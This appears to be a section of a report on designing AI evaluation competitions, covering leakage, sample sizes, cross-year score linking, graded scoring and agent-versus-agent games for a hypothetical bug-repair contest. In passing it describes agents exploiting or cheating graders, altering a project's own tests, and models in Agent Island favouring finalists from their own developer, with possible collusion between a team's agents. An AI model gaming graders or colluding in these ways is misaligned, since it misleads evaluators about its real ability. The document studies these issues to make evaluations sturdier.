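| Competition or test | Why the problems are unseen | Who holds them | Feedback to entrants | Where agents run | Main remaining fault |
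|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | They aren't | Everyone | Unlimited | Anywhere | Contamination |
| Kaggle code competitions | Kaggle hides them | Kaggle | Scores on part of the hidden data | Kaggle's computers, offline | Adaptive overfitting, usually slight |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors keep writing new ones | Arena and the model companies | Ratings, some of them private | Mostly companies' servers | Selective reporting |
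| FrontierMath | Epoch AI withholds them | Epoch AI and, for most problems, OpenAI | Published scores | Mostly companies' servers | Contamination |
| ARC Prize games | They differ in kind from the public ones | ARC Prize and Kaggle | Scores on hidden games | Kaggle's computers, offline | Contamination, if practice on look-alikes counts |
| AIMO Prize | Mathematicians write new ones | The organisers and Kaggle | A few scores | Kaggle's computers, offline | Contamination by similar old questions |
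| AI Cyber Challenge | Experts plant new flaws | The organisers | Unscored rehearsals | Cloud computers | Grader exploitation, unless people check repairs |
| K Prize | They don't exist at the deadline | Nobody, then the organisers | Scores on earlier problems | Kaggle's computers, offline | Grader exploitation |
| Metaculus | The answers don't exist yet | Nobody | Scores as events happen | Builders' computers, online | Grader exploitation, by gaming the scoring rule |

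The later a problem or its answer comes into existence, the fewer people entrants have to trust. But waiting for new problems doesn't improve the grader, so grader exploitation remains in the last two rows. Admitting models that run on their owners' servers usually means giving up some secrecy, and only forecasting avoids this.

### Are competitions the "gold standard"?

Sculley and colleagues argue that AI evaluation should treat competitions as its "gold standard". They start from the premise that people want to know how a system handles tasks it has never seen. Under their strict rule about leaks, each test can be used only once, so researchers can't evaluate systems at different times on a fixed test over several years. They need a repeatable procedure for making new tests, and they need to run all the competing systems on each one at the same time.

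In a Kaggle contest, thousands of teams already face the same new task together, under rules that Kaggle has tightened over years of dealing with cheats. Because any one contest is only a snapshot, Sculley and colleagues also want researchers to combine results from many contests, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

All eleven researchers worked at Kaggle at the time, so they were recommending their employer's product. Their argument about leakage is still good, but it gives weaker support to the claim that competitions are the best kind of evidence overall.

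Outsiders can't reproduce a result on problems they can't see. Sculley and colleagues accept this loss to prevent leaks, but it may be avoidable, because an organiser who uses each problem once can publish everything afterwards. The 2026 ARC Prize winners' programs are open source and run offline, according to Faisal, so anyone with the problems could repeat the contest. The lack of reproducibility is a much more serious problem for a test that stays secret for years, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

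Limits on computing power are a more serious difficulty. Frieder had one graphics card and nine hours for the ARC-AGI-3 games, while ARC Prize spent about $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with the Standard harness. A contest with such limits can find the best small offline agent but can't show what the strongest commercial models can do. Sculley and colleagues' rule makes this worse because it counts sending a problem to a commercial model as leaking it. They suggest that companies adopt a common standard against collecting or training on test data, which would help if outsiders could check compliance.

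Prizes also reward work that matters mainly in the contest. Frieder's team rewrote part of the software that runs the model to fit the model in the available memory, and trained a smaller model to speed up the main model's output. One of their entries switched to a differently trained version of the model after six hours. This engineering is skilful and some of it is useful elsewhere, but a buyer with ordinary access to a large model would need little of it. A contest can reduce the problem by setting computing limits close to what its intended users can afford.

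New problems take a lot of work to make, and their graders often take more. Dong and colleagues cite the OSWorld team, who reported spending twice as much effort on the grader for each desktop software task as on the task itself. Sculley and colleagues treat the steady stream of Kaggle contests as a ready supply of new problems, but most of those contests ask for predictions from data, and few test agents.

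For agents, faulty or exploitable graders have done at least as much damage as leakage, so the larger weakness is that Sculley and colleagues consider leakage the most important fault in AI evaluation. BenchJack's attacks on graders, for instance, could have worked just as well on new problems that had never leaked. Sculley and colleagues may still be right about models that answer questions.

### A competition for bug-repair agents

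Suppose an organiser wants to run a yearly contest for agents that repair software. The organiser first writes down the claim that the result should support, because most other choices depend on it. The claim is that one agent repairs a larger share of newly reported bugs in open-source projects than another, when both work offline and spend at most $2 of computing per bug. The organiser also decides that differences under 5 percentage points don't matter. The $2 limit is realistic, since Dong and colleagues found that four of the best agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, typically cost between $0.44 and $2.47 per run.

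A competition's results apply to a model and its harness together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that SWE-bench Verified entries using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine harnesses had scores up to 29.8 points apart. Some harnesses beat a rival when both used one model but lost to it when both used another, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness can't correct the results. The organiser can also run each model in a plain harness, although the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed that a plain harness can favour some models too.

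The bugs come from reports that users file after entries close, as in the K Prize. The organiser also waits until then to draw the projects at random. Engineers write new tests for each bug instead of reusing the original programmer's tests. Another engineer then repairs the bug without seeing the official fix, and a coding agent tries to cheat the grader. Nobody who writes or checks problems may enter the contest, a rule that follows Cruz and Aji.

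Many bugs will fail these checks. If they pass at the same rate as the school maths problems in GSM1k, the organiser would need about 1,840 bugs to get the 1,050 used here. The K Prize had 120 bugs after about three months, so this contest would have to cover many more projects, and probably several programming languages.

### How many problems it needs

A small test can't support the claim. An agent that repairs 34 of 50 bugs scores 68%, and the standard error is

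√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 6.6 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 55% to 81%. *sudo L7* (2026) describes a leaderboard for coding agents with 60 tasks, each attempted three times. Even if all 180 attempts were independent, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of 7.3 points either way. Gaps of up to 6 points among the leading models are within the noise, but Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 is not.

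An organiser can compare two agents more precisely by looking at the problems that only one of them solves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this improvement "free" because it needs no extra testing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it for general use.

Suppose agent A alone repairs 12.5% of the bugs and agent B alone repairs 7.5%. They disagree on 20% of the bugs, and A leads by 5 points. Count each bug as +1 if only A repairs it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this count is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975. For a measured lead of 5 points, the 95% interval excludes zero when the number of bugs is at least

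*n* = 1.96² × 0.1975 / 0.05² ≈ 300.

That is still too few for planning a contest. If A's true lead is 5 points, the measured lead will be smaller than that about half the time, and a test of 300 bugs will then miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead, the organiser needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1975 / 0.05² ≈ 620.

If the agents had attempted separate sets of bugs and scored around 65%, each set would have needed about 1,400. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect:

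| Lead, with disagreement on 20% of problems | Problems for a measured lead of this size to exclude zero | Problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 73 | 150 |
| 5 points | 300 | 620 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 3,900 |

The assumption of 20% is reasonable. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring agents in the top thirty of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, typically disagreed on 57 of 299 problems, or 19%. On SWE-bench Verified, they typically disagreed on 61 of 500, or 12%. But neighbours' totals typically differed by only one problem, and the researchers could not distinguish the agents in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs on either test. On the full SWE-bench test, which has 2,294 problems and a much wider range of scores, they could distinguish the agents in 14 of 23 pairs.

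Discarding bugs that every leading agent repairs widens the spread of scores but doesn't help to tell two agents apart, because a bug that both repair never affected the comparison between them. When Liu and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified, the spread among the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but they still couldn't separate any two neighbours in the ranking. Problems help when the agents disagree on them and one agent wins more often. If two agents disagree on 11% of problems and one wins 60% of those, a set of about 900 problems would be enough to show a difference.

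Repeated runs add precision without requiring new bugs. If half the variance in the example comes from chance differences between runs, three runs per bug reduce the number of bugs needed from 620 to about 410. Further runs help less, because they can't correct for an unlucky selection of bugs. Bugs from one project can overlap, as related forecasting questions do, so the organiser should take only a few from each project. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage was three times the naive one.

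Finally, a contest with ten finalists involves nine comparisons with the leader, and each is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. To keep the overall risk of a false difference at 5%, the organiser can replace 1.96 in the formula with 2.77. With three runs per bug, the requirement then rises to about 690. The design therefore uses 700 bugs for the final:

| Set | Bugs | When users reported them | Purpose |
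|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 200 | Before the deadline | Scores while entries are open |
| Selection | 150 | After the deadline | Choosing ten finalists |
| Final | 700 | After the deadline | Ranking the finalists |

### Running the contest

**Feedback.** Each team may submit one agent a week for twelve weeks and sees only its total score on the 200 feedback bugs. The organiser could use the Ladder here, but this would make little difference to the result, because these bugs don't count towards it.

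**Isolation.** At the deadline, each team submits its complete agent, including the model, and the organiser freezes it. The agents work offline with a saved copy of the documentation and software packages they are likely to need. The grader runs on a separate machine. Closed models compete in a separate ranking, because the organiser can't freeze them or stop their owners from seeing the bugs. Cruz and Aji suggest giving such a model some problems twice to find out whether it has changed during the test. One different answer from an agent would mean little, so the organiser should look at all the repeated results together.

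The rules should also cover breakdowns. Cruz and Aji propose one retry if the organiser's equipment fails and none for other failures. If the organiser finds a fault in the grader, every entry has to run again, not just the one that exposed it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* describes a grader that scored conversations only if they ended in certain ways and recorded the others as failures. Fixing the grader raised one harness's score from 30% to 43%, level with its rival.

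**Re-scoring.** All the frozen agents attempt the 150 selection bugs, and the best ten go on to the final. Only the new results count, as in the remedy for selective reporting on Chatbot Arena. A score on 150 bugs has a standard error of almost 4 points, so a shortlist of two or three could easily leave out the best agent. If 300 teams enter and each agent spends the full $2 per bug, computing costs $90,000 for the selection stage and $42,000 for three runs of the final.

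The organiser should then publish tiers instead of exact ranks. Liu and colleagues start at the top of the table and begin a new tier whenever an agent does significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified fall into three tiers this way, or two with a stricter correction for repeated comparisons. Splitting the main prize equally within the top tier would be fairer than giving it all to an agent whose lead of two repaired bugs may be due to chance.

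**Publication.** After the final, the organiser releases the bugs, the graders and every agent's result on every bug, and outsiders check the files against hashes published before scoring. Teams then have a few weeks to appeal before the organiser awards the prizes. Results for individual bugs allow paired comparisons, which totals alone don't. Liu and colleagues could audit SWE-bench only because its maintainers publish such results. However, 54% of the entries on SWE-bench Verified had no single usable model name, so this contest requires each entry to state its model, harness and version.

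### Comparing one year with the next

When the bugs change every year, a higher score may just mean the bugs were easier. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that exam designers solve this problem by linking two tests through shared questions or test-takers.

Rerunning last year's agents is the easiest way to link scores across years, because the organiser already has frozen copies of them. Suppose last year's winner scored 68% last year and 58% on this year's bugs, while this year's winner scores 66%. The new winner is 8 points better on the same bugs, although the winning score has fallen. The old winner's 10-point drop doesn't show exactly how much harder the new bugs are, because some of last year's 68% was probably luck.

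A few reference agents may be enough to link scores on old and new problems. Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, into an old half and a harder new half. Running three reference agents on both halves linked them almost as accurately as rerunning every old model, with a loss of 1 to 3 points. But the reference agents need to cover a wide range of ability, because an agent that fails on every new bug provides no information. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation test, uses 20 reference models with win rates about 5 points apart, from roughly 2% to 96%. It also announces when a change to this group makes scores incomparable with earlier ones.

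Even good reference agents don't justify adding the same correction to every score. METR's Time Horizon measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares seven systems on two versions of it. A system that scored twice as high as another on the old version typically scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one.

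Frozen agents that run offline can't leak the new bugs, but a closed reference model can because its owner receives them. The owner may also withdraw or change the model before the next round.

Problems reused from one year to the next are the most likely to leak. In this contest they would have to be something like 70 bugs in unpublished code, because the fixes for ordinary GitHub bugs soon become public. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes how exam providers watch for questions that become easier over time, which may mean that test-takers have seen them. The organiser could similarly compare the winner's lead over a reference agent on new and reused bugs. If this year's winner leads by 8 points on the new bugs but by 20 on the reused ones, the reused bugs may have leaked. With only 70 reused bugs, though, this 12-point difference is about twice its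 standard error, so the check would miss smaller leaks.

As a third link, the organiser could pay human programmers each year to attempt a sample of the bugs, and use their success rate to judge whether the bugs have become harder. The programmers may leak the bugs by discussing them or pasting them into a chatbot. This doesn't matter for offline agents that are already frozen, but it could still distort the ranking of closed models, so the programmers should start after those models have finished. The organiser also has to recruit people of similar skill each year and keep them from using AI tools, or the human baseline will rise along with the agents.

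### Giving credit for better solutions

A pass/fail test treats a barely adequate solution and an excellent one alike, so it can hide differences between models. The problems in ALE-Bench have no perfect answer, and programs compete for the highest score. In November 2026, Dong and colleagues counted a problem as passed if the model beat the median human, and found that they couldn't separate any of the top ten models. The original contest scores separated the same ten into three tiers.

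Raising the pass mark so that a model had to match the contest winner separated the newest models into two tiers. But 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem, so the test could not distinguish among them.

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose graders measure a quantity, compare it with a threshold and then discard the measurement. Pass/fail scoring couldn't separate three of the models. On one task, every run by those three passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast as before, and the other two made it 1.3 times as fast.

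Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps such differences. For a task such as speeding up a program, let *J* be the agent's result, *J*₀ the starting point and *J*ᵣ an expert's result. A solution that fails the ordinary tests scores 0. Any other scores

log(*J*/*J*₀) / log(*J*ᵣ/*J*₀),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If an expert made a program four times as fast, an agent that doubles its speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. The maximum prevents one spectacular result from deciding the ranking.

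Graded scores would help only part of a bug-repair contest. About 20% of the Terminal-Bench tasks had a suitable quantity to measure, but none of the 30 sampled from SWE-bench Verified did. For example, a login page either accepts an empty password or it doesn't. Graded scores also worked worse than pass/fail on MLE-bench, where pass/fail already separated the leading models and a few extreme results blurred the differences in graded scores. The organiser could include a group of slow programs to speed up and report the scores for those separately.

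Another option is to grade repairs against a list of criteria. Pigott's coding test does this, and four models' scores on it spanned 34.8 points, while their scores on a different test were within 0.9 points of one another. The two tests also used different problems and harnesses, so the grading method may explain only part of the difference. Criteria can cover things that software tests miss, such as whether the agent altered the project's own tests, but the organiser has to ensure that graders apply them consistently.

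### Games between agents

When agents play against each other, every opponent creates new situations for the others, and nobody has to write an answer key. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives this as a reason for launching Kaggle Game Arena, where models play one another at strategic games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) points out that the difficulty also rises as opponents improve. In February 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 models led the chess and Werewolf rankings. This is a reason to let outsiders help choose the games, although it doesn't show bias, since a chess result is hard to dispute.

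*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example for software agents. In each tournament, agents write programs that play a game such as poker or tank combat. The programs compete for 15 rounds, and between rounds the agents study the records and improve their code. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments across six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall but only fourth at poker, so the choice of games can decide the winner.

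Results between agents measure only relative skill, so if all the agents improve equally, their ratings stay the same. To address this, Yang and colleagues also had models climb two ladders of programs written by people. None of the models, all from 2025, reached the top of either ladder. Such fixed opponents can serve as reference agents from year to year, but teams can prepare for them once they are public.

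Games with more than two players also let agents cheat by helping each other. In *Agent Island*, by Murphy (2026), seven models negotiate, vote each other out and then choose a winner. Over 999 games, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if it came from their own developer. This happened without anyone arranging it, but in a contest with a prize, one team could enter several agents and have them collude. An organiser would therefore do better to use two-player games and allow each team one agent.

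Agents can also prepare for a familiar game even when the opponent is new. Chess and poker have huge literatures, and an agent can practise either against copies of itself without limit. To test how agents cope with something unfamiliar, an organiser would have to keep the rules secret until entries close, and invent another game for the next round.
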